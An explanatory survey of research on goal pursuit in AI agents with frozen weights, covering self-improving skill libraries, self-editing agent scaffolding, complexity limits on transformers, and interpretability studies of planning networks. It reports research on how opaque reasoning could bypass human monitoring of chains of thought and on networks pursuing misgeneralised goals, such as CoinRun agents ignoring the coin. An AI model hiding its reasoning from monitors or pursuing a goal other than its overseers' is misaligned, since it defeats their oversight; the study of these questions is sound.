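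The team also moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. Voyager completed all twelve attempts. Without its library it still completed eleven, but it needed more rounds. AutoGPT completed none on its own and four with Voyager's library. The library therefore stored something useful to a different agent, although GPT-4 could manage most of these tasks without it.

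Voyager came up with its own tasks, but they all served an aim that a person had written in the prompt, "to discover as many diverse things as possible". In the terms used here, Voyager invented subgoals for an assigned goal that had no end point. It relied on what GPT-4 had already learned about the game from the internet, and it still sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword.

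### Skills that improve with use

Voyager adds programs to its library once they work. *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) describes a system that also rewrites old skills when they fail. Each skill is a folder of instructions, prompts and code. After a wrong answer, a language model reads the record of the attempt, decides which skill was most at fault and rewrites it. The software tests the new version and restores the old one if the new one fails. If a skill keeps failing, the system redesigns it or creates another.

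One equation shows how behaviour can improve while the model stays the same:

$$P_t(a \mid s) = \sum_{k \in L_t} r_t(k \mid s)\, f(a \mid s, k)$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the whole system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ at time $t$, $L_t$ is the library at that time, $r_t$ is the probability that the system retrieves skill $k$, and $f$ is the probability that the frozen model takes the action after reading that skill. Suppose the library has one relevant skill, and the model repairs a type of bug 30 per cent of the time when it uses that skill. The system then writes a better skill that raises the same model's success rate to 90 per cent. If it retrieves the new skill 80 per cent of the time and the old one otherwise, the overall success rate rises to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78, although $f$ has not changed.

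The team tested the system with Gemini-3.1-Flash on two sets of hard questions, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. The system practised on some questions and then answered others. For comparison, the team ran a version that could retrieve skills but not improve them.

| Test | Skills, before and after | Without improvement | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 65 questions | 5 → 41 | 52.3% | 66.0% |
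| Humanity's Last Exam, 342 questions | 5 → 235 | 17.9% | 38.7% |

The result on Humanity's Last Exam is stronger than the one on GAIA. The gap on GAIA is about nine questions, and most of the skills refined during practice never came up in the test, so it is unclear what produced the gain. Humanity's Last Exam groups its questions by subject, and the system often reused a skill from one biology question on another.

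During practice, however, a judge compared each answer with the correct one. A deployed agent rarely has an answer key, though tests can partly replace one for a maintenance agent. The team had also trained a small neural network to retrieve skills. In a separate test, this training raised the success rate only from 79 to 80 per cent, so it probably explains little of the improvement.

### Agents that edit their own scaffolding

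Systems like Voyager write new skills, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) observes that they don't rewrite the machinery that improves them. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that learned new procedures for learning or deciding, and they warned that learning such procedures could break an agent or let it subvert its designers' intentions.

The idea itself is older. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a project that included Jeff Clune, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple programming agent, which has a command line and a tool for editing files, and repeats these steps:

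1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those that score well and have few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
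5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing a few lines instead of a whole file. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

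Two comparisons suggest why this worked. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the software kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later changes harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that always kept the top scorer would have discarded them.

The SWE-bench score is probably a little too high, because the software picked the best agent partly by its results on the same tasks. Testing each agent on the benchmark it did not evolve on avoids this problem. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent improved only from 20 to 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

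The model's weights stayed frozen throughout, and the agents could not change the benchmark used to evaluate them or how the software picked parents and maintained the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) relaxes some of these limits by letting the agent edit the procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. But as long as a fixed score determines which changes count as improvements, the system has an assigned goal, however much of its code it rewrites. Zhang and colleagues say that a truly open-ended process would not be tied to a single objective, and suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents.

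### A lasting goal without a changing network

A system can pursue a goal over many calls even if its network doesn't retain the goal between them. On each call, the loop supplies the goal, the record so far and the current situation, and the network only has to choose a sensible next step. If it does this reliably, the system can pursue the goal for as long as someone keeps the loop running.

Long jobs require an agent to be very reliable. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of an error that nothing later corrected, fewer than one run in a hundred would complete 500 steps without such an error. This is why checks such as Voyager's test for completed tasks matter so much.

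A goal can outlast the network that first pursued it. Zhang and colleagues took the best SWE-bench agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the original scaffolding with the same model, so the improvements also worked for a network that had played no part in making them. A company could likewise replace the model in its maintenance agent and keep the goal, the notes and the tools.

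The case for open-endedness is more tentative. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that new material can reach a frozen model through its context. A growing library supplies such material, and each program in it makes others easier to write, so a system could in principle keep producing new things while its network stays the same. No experiment described here ran long enough to show this. The gains in Memento-Skills shrank with each round of practice, which the paper interprets as convergence, the opposite of open-endedness. But the system practised on a fixed set of questions, so we should expect some levelling off.

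### What the network must already be able to do

Critics can object that notes and tools don't help a network that can't use them, so the important abilities must already be in the weights. There is good evidence for this. Voyager did far worse when GPT-3.5 wrote its programs. In *ReAct*, smaller versions of PaLM did worse on a question-answering test when they combined thoughts and actions than when they used any of three simpler methods. The combination worked best only after Yao and colleagues trained the models on 3,000 successful examples, which changed their weights.

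Defenders can reply that the model is necessary but is not the whole agent. Voyager found 93 per cent fewer items without its curriculum, even though it still used GPT-4. Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine support both sides. Its evolved scaffolding raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19 to 59.5 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23 to 33 per cent. The better scaffolding helped both models, but Claude could make much more use of it. A later section covers attempts to measure the two contributions separately.

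The reply also depends on a distinction between being able to use notes and already knowing what they contain. A network that learns to read instructions during training can follow instructions written years later, much as someone who learned to read at school can learn from a book published after they left. This is enough for the Windows variable, and probably for most of what a maintenance agent needs to remember. It doesn't answer Byrnes's doubt about the textbook on an unfamiliar science. If he is right, a skill library wouldn't solve the problem, because the same network has to write the skills and understand them later.

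## What a network with frozen weights can compute

Byrnes's doubt about the textbook depends partly on how much a transformer can work out before producing its next token. The number of layers limits how many steps it can take when each step needs the result of the one before. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this limit and about how far a model can exceed it by writing down intermediate steps.

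### One pass through the layers

To choose a token, the software runs the context through all the layers once, which researchers call a forward pass. Each layer computes a list of activations for every token in the context. In outline:

$$h_i^{\ell} = f^{\ell}\Big(h_i^{\ell-1},\ \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell}\, h_j^{\ell-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ denotes the activations of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, $f^{\ell}$ is the layer's operation, and $\alpha_{ij}^{\ell}$ is how much token $j$ counts when the layer processes token $i$. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the layer below. In a network with 100 layers, the longest chain of dependent steps is therefore 100 layers long, whether the context holds ten tokens or a million. A longer context only adds work that each layer does in parallel.

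Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives the model a list of shuffles. The model could follow the ball through the shuffles one at a time, which takes as many steps as there are shuffles. A faster method is to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one shuffle remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for a million, so a network with 100 layers might manage a very long list. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and many problems have no known shortcut of this kind.

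### The circuit bound

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made the limit exact by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes some bits and reports whether at least, or at most, a certain number of them are 1. An "at most three" gate outputs 0 for the input 110011, because four of its bits are 1. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their size grows no faster than a polynomial. The result is

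$$\text{one-pass transformers} \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

where $\mathsf{P}$ is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers widely believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{P}$, but nobody has proved it.

The proof assumes that every value in the network has at most $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. That is enough to record a position in the text but not to store the whole text in one place. A value with $c \log n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible settings, so a circuit of depth 3 can act as a lookup table for any operation on it. Each layer needs three lookups in a row (to score the other tokens, to weight their activations and to combine the results) and two long sums. If a long sum takes depth $d_\oplus$, a transformer with $d$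 layers needs a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

The extra 3 at the start is for encoding the tokens. The input length $n$ does not appear, so the depth is the same for any length of text.

One problem this is thought to exclude resembles one the maintenance agent might face. Given a list of required packages and rules such as "if A and B are installed, C must be too" and "C and D can't be installed together", the task is to decide whether a legal installation exists. The natural method is to apply the rules until nothing new follows, and each round may depend on the last. Logicians call this problem Horn-clause satisfiability. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{P}$, no transformer of this kind can solve it correctly in one pass for inputs of every length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* also lists as excluded a general form of AI planning, where a program has to find actions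 that lead to a goal.

The assumption about precision doesn't matter much. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than any practical system uses. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a tighter limit for the more realistic case in which numbers have a fixed number of bits and the hardware rounds after every addition. That limit is the class $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which has no threshold gates. Circuits in that class can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results for transformers that answer directly tend to put them inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

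All of these results concern inputs that grow without limit. A particular model might solve every installation problem that fits in its context window. Merrill and Sabharwal point this out, and they also exclude models that take in their own earlier output, as language models normally do.

### Writing down intermediate steps

A chain of thought is text that a model writes to work something out before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much this text adds to what the model can compute depends on its length. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input.

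| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need very little memory, and no known problem benefits |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$ |

The results in the last two rows assume an idealized form of attention and a slight change to how the layers rescale their inputs. With no limit on the length of the text, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

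The proof by Li and colleagues shows most clearly why writing out intermediate results helps. For a small circuit that computes "$x_2$ and not $x_1$", with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the model writes one token per gate. It first looks up $x_1$ and writes 1, the value of "not $x_1$". It then looks up $x_2$ and the token it has just written, and writes 1 again, which is the answer. Each token takes only a few layers, because it needs at most two lookups and one simple operation. A circuit with a thousand gates in a row would take a thousand tokens but the same few layers, because each written result goes back in at the bottom of the network.

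Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on several problems, including the composition of shuffles of five items. Without intermediate steps, accuracy on this task was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing one number out of five. With intermediate steps, networks with more than a small number of layers solved it. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the network more information to learn from, the researchers trained another version to predict the same partial results without being able to read them back in. On the problems that seem to need serial work, this version always did worse than the one that could read them.

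### How much the written tokens carry

In a model with 100 layers, the longest path through a single pass is 100 layer steps. If the model writes 10,000 tokens and each depends on the one before, the longest path through the whole text is 100 × 10,000, or a million, layer steps.

However, little information returns to the first layer between passes. With a vocabulary of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) tokens, each sampled token carries at most 17 bits, so all 10,000 tokens carry at most 170,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes.

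The activations of earlier tokens carry far more information. The software usually stores what later tokens need from them to avoid recomputing it. If each layer produces 8,192 16-bit numbers per token, 100 layers produce about 1.6 megabytes of activations for each token. Later tokens can use a layer's activations only at higher layers. According to the layer equation, layer 81 of a new token can use what layer 80 computed for an earlier one, which leaves 20 layers to process it. Layer 1 of the new token can use that result only if the model has put it into words.

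A reader of Byrnes's essay argued that a single pass can imitate only a limited number of gradient descent updates, however long the context is. Each update needs the result of the previous one, so the number is at most roughly proportional to the number of layers. Writing allows more updates, but copying even a small network this way takes a lot of text. A million weights of 16 bits each take up two million bytes, or about 940,000 tokens when written out, and a literal imitation would have to write them out again after each update. A model that learns by writing would therefore need to record short, useful conclusions instead.

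Safety researchers have begun to measure this limit because, if long reasoning has to pass through text, people can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation the model can perform without steps that people can interpret. This depth includes operations within layers, so it is much larger than the number of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) finds that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in openly available models, so newer models have gained few extra serial steps per token.

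The 17-bit connection is a feature of ordinary token-by-token writing, and other fixed architectures need not have it. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole stretch of text over many rounds and passes long lists of numbers between rounds as well as tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth of 608,016 if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, and 23,571 if they can. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model is 21,235.

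### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes imagines a model trained on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed. The model is then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes asks whether it could answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the ideas further.

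Byrnes predicts that a model with frozen weights couldn't learn linear algebra by reading textbooks. A typical sentence in a linear algebra textbook explains one unfamiliar concept using others, and the model would have to understand enough of this in a single pass to write a useful first token. Its weights would be the same on the next pass, so the textbook and whatever the model had just written would both be as unfamiliar as before. A student with the same books might need weeks, but her brain would change as she read. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to learn the subject.

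A reader replied that the model could write explanations suited to its own early layers. Eigenvectors make a good example. Take the table of numbers

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and apply it to the pair (1, 1). The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result is (3, 3), three times the original pair, and a pair that a table only stretches or shrinks in this way is an eigenvector of the table. A model that knew only arithmetic could write this down in familiar terms. Its early layers could then make use of the sentence quickly, and the activations at the end of the sentence could hold a richer version of the idea for later use. The reader added that reinforcement learning could favour models that write such explanations well. It could also teach a model to notice that it hasn't understood something and try another explanation.

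Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain helpful explanations. He argued that anything the model writes just adds to the textbook, and the network still has only one pass in which to understand the combined text. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass, because understanding them takes more successive steps than the network has layers. The reader agreed that this would settle the question if true, but thought a suitable text might well exist for a near-future model.

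Byrnes may be right about this, but nobody has counted the steps. Suppose the concepts have ten levels, and each concept is defined in terms of three from the level below. Spelling out a top-level concept in everyday language would take $3^{10}$, or 59,049, basic terms, so explanations in familiar words soon become too long. The network doesn't need to do this, because the definitions are in its context and each group of layers can work out one level for all the terms at once. At five layers per level, this takes 50 of the 100 layers and leaves 50 for using the concept, but at ten layers per level it leaves none. Byrnes's prediction depends on quantities such as the number of levels and the layers needed for each, which he doesn't estimate.

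The theorems do refute one version of Byrnes's argument, that frozen weights make such learning impossible however much the model writes. With enough tokens, a suitable transformer could carry out any algorithm, including one that trains a second network on the textbook. Byrnes accepts that a model could do this by imitating a Turing machine without understanding what the machine was doing, but he considers it unrealistic.

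In the same discussion, someone asked whether it would help if the first layer could use the last layer's activations from the previous token. It might, even though the first layer's weights would not have been trained on the new concepts. The bandit network could learn about a machine its weights had not been trained on, because the weights contained a way of learning and the network stored what it learned in its state.

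### The closest real experiment

Nobody appears to have published the linear algebra experiment. The closest test used talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained only on text from before 1931. They gave models like it a few example Python functions and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct, and ran the same test on models with the same architecture trained on the modern web.

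According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, talkie wrote one-line Python programs, and its developers say the ability has "a long way to go". This is roughly what Byrnes would expect, but it is weak evidence for his view. The model is small by current standards, and it received a handful of examples instead of a textbook. It also learned something from its context, since its training data predates Python.

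The project also shows how hard a clean test would be. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations got into the training text despite a filter. Linear algebra would be harder to remove, because physics, statistics and computing all use it. Removing all the text that uses it might also remove the background needed to follow the textbook. If the model then failed, it would be hard to say why.

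### Suitable weights and the training that finds them

The proofs about written steps show that suitable weights exist by constructing them. The construction by Li and colleagues allows a different network for each input length, and it puts a list of the circuit's gates in the network's position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position. A mathematician who already knows the circuit can fill in this list, but gradient descent would have to find it.

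Li and colleagues used gradient descent to train their networks to predict intermediate steps that the researchers had designed by hand. They also tested whether a network could predict each step when the earlier ones were correct, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes. A reward for the final answer alone would give much less guidance. If a network tracked 20 shuffles and got one wrong, it would usually give the wrong answer and receive no reward for the 19 it got right. Similarly, in Duan and colleagues' bandit experiments, the architecture could hold a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning found.

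Large language models have an advantage over these small networks because they are pretrained on many worked solutions written by people. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen reasoning habits they already have. For a science that nobody has written about, pretraining can supply only general habits, such as trying small cases and checking each step. The reader who disagreed with Byrnes thinks further training could turn such habits into a way of learning new concepts, though an inefficient one.

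## Whether gradient descent produces networks that pursue goals

Training may never find weights that make a network carry out a long computation or pursue a goal, even if such weights exist. Gradient descent might instead produce a network that only reacts well to familiar situations. Researchers can best check this in small networks that play games, because they can read and change the networks' activations during play.

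### A box-pushing network with no planning module

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Because the game seems to require planning, several groups had built planning procedures into their networks.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a network called DRC that has no built-in planning. Nothing in its design simulates moves or compares their results. The network has three layers that carry a state from one move to the next, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. Reinforcement learning set the weights, with rewards for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing the level. The table shows how many new levels each type of network solved after a billion steps of training.

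| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves | 84% |
| Plain recurrent network | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Step-by-step value calculation | 56% |

These levels came from the easiest of three sets. A nine-layer version trained on harder levels solved 80 per cent of the hardest set.

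Guez and colleagues also made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels they solved by about 5 percentage points. The weights and the board were the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from changes in the network's state. We would expect this from a network that was working out a plan, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might also benefit from more time.

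### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC network and looked for plans inside it. They used probes to test whether its activations contained information about future moves. For every square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it and, if so, whether up, down, left or right.

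Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. The probe gives each answer a score,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y}$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 activations for the square, $w_k$ is a list of 32 numbers that the probe has learned for answer $k$, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results. The highest score gives the prediction. Probes that received the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the network must have computed most of this information itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the network had five extra steps before its first move.

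A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. To make the network represent a different answer for a square, they added that answer's list to the square's activations:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

For example, suppose there are two activations, (2, 0.5), and the list for "right" is (1, 0) and the list for "never" is (0, 2). "Right" scores 2 and "never" scores 1. Adding the "never" list changes the activations to (2, 2.5), so "never" now scores 5 and "right" still scores 2.

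They used this on levels where the network normally takes the shorter of two routes. They added "never" along the shorter route and a direction leading into the longer one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the test with lists from untrained, random probes.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
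| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better, so the network's choice of route depends on these activations. But the levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on hard levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the direction the network represented for a box changed the next push as intended in 49 per cent of cases. Some of the intended pushes would have trapped the box, so they also counted a case as a success if the change worked for any of the three other directions. By that standard, the figure was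 82.5 per cent. Changing the direction represented for the player rarely worked, even by the looser standard. The network therefore seems to plan mostly the boxes' movements, with the player's steps following from that plan.

The network had also learned to get extra steps of computation by walking in circles, much as a language model gets them by writing. It sometimes did this before a push that it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times.

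### How the network builds its plan

At first it was unclear whether the network compared alternative plans. The 2024 study found no sign that it gave each plan a value and chose the best, and tentatively concluded that it did no such search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the network's planning method from its weights.

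They found that individual activations stand for moves such as "push the box on this square to the right". The network starts a path at each box and another at each target, and fixed patterns in the weights extend both, one square at a time. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 5. The network first marks "push right" on square 1 and on square 4, next to the target. Extending both paths by one square marks squares 2 and 3, which completes the route. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. When a box has two possible paths, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

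Erasing what these activations had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other activations. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the group used their account of its method to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also found a small difference between the reward and what the network computes, which means gradient descent produced a method that earns the reward without fully representing it. Training subtracts 0.1 points for every step, but the strength of a path in the network doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects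 to the target first, and the researchers were able to use this to make the network take the longer one.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have studied planning in small Sokoban-playing networks for years. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a network with a search program, but the network can also choose moves alone, in one pass through its 15 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that single pass takes future moves into account.

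Leela's network treats each square of the board as a token. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles with one winning move and used a method called activation patching:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the winning move.
2. They make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects that of a weaker network.
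3. They copy the activations of one square at one layer from the changed board into a run on the original board.
4. They measure how far the probability of the winning move falls.

The square the player would move a piece to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the winning move from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the change to the board, had an effect equivalent to lowering it from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe could also identify the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy.

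These figures come from puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, so they show that look-ahead occurs but don't measure how often. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this behavior varies greatly from position to position.

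Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer would have produced. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the solution but the final layer gave a different move. All the usual signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, but most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

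Leela has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. If we think of the network as having the goal of winning, then in these cases it had the information it needed to pursue that goal but chose a worse move.

### An agent with goal-specific reflexes

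Other agents do well even though no one has found any planning in them. Craftax is a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft that rewards many different achievements, so it seems a good place for a network to develop a general ability to pursue one goal after another. A researcher trained a transformer with five million weights on a billion steps of Craftax and then tried to redirect it.

Probes could predict which item the agent would gather or make next, but probes that received only the game's observations were about as accurate. Adding the probes' lists to the activations, the same method used in Sokoban, did not make the agent pursue a different item.

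A second method worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and found the weights that had changed most. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of these weights into the original agent made it do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two rewards, the agent mostly pursued both.

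One explanation is that the agent has a separate set of reflexes for each goal, and the transplant strengthens one set. The agent doesn't seem to have a general planner that could work toward any goal. The evidence that it lacks one is weaker than the evidence for planning in Sokoban, since a planner might exist in a form that the probes couldn't detect. But in Craftax the next useful action is often obvious from the current screen, and training does little to favor a planner where reflexes earn the same reward.

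### Which goal does the network learn?

A network can also be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the networks still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

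The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. Which one the network learned depended on other factors, such as which was easier to detect.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and define it by comparing two explanations of the network's behaviour in the new situation. One explanation treats it as an agent maximising some reward, and the other treats it as a device following fixed rules with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when

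$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

on average, while the reward it earns is low. Here $\tau$ is a record of the network's behaviour, and each $p$ is the probability of that record under one of the explanations. This is close to the predictive definition of goal-directed behaviour that MacDermott and colleagues use. A network that bumped into walls would fail the condition, because its behaviour would give no reason to ascribe a goal to it.

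Success rates can mislead because a network can reach a goal without pursuing it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained network got the coin in 59 per cent of levels with random placement, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained network tended to keep moving right even when that took it past the coin, and most of the coins it got were on its way.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which networks trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. A few cases that separate the two goals can therefore be enough, at least in a simple game. But it is hard to know in advance which goals need to be separated.

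In a further experiment, the network had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, and the network routinely collected all the keys, including those it didn't need, before opening the remaining chests. Collecting spare keys was not an assigned goal and did not serve one, so it technically fits the definition of a self-originated goal. But it came directly from what training had rewarded, and it doesn't suggest that the network could develop further goals.

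A network may also have no single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

### Predicting the goal from the training

If training determines which goal a network learns, we should be able to predict the goal from the training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with 298 networks that move through mazes to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Some networks trained on one target, and others trained on one target and then on a second. Some mazes also contained an object that earned no reward.

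Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents mostly had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although training had given them no reason to. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, much like a chess player's rating. For agents trained without the extra objects, the scores predicted which object the agent reached first more often in about 90 per cent of pairs that had not been used to calculate them.

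Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second, even when the second target lacked the preferred feature. When the two targets shared a feature, the network learned less about what was new in the second.

Their model of these effects replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, $w$, which determine the value of every object:

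$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here $\phi$ lists the object's features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and $S$ describes how strongly the network responds to each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. Training on a target moves $w$ until the target's value reaches a fixed level, $1/\tau$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^{2}}\, S^{T}\phi$$

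Suppose the fixed level is 5, the network responds twice as strongly to shape as to colour, and it doesn't confuse features. The network starts with every value at zero and trains on a red cross. For the two relevant features, $S^T\phi$ is (1, 2), whose squared length is 5, so $w$ becomes (1, 2). Multiplying by the strengths again gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4.

Now the network trains on a black cross. Its cross shape already gives it a value of 4, so training only has to add 1. Training adds 0.8 to the value of cross and 0.2 to the value of black. The table compares the result with that of a network trained only on the black cross.

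| Object | After red cross | After red cross, then black cross | After black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Black cross | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Red ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black ring | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The network trained in two stages still prefers the red cross, although the second stage rewarded only the black one. Someone who watched it in the second-stage mazes would see it go reliably to black crosses and could easily conclude that reaching them was its goal.

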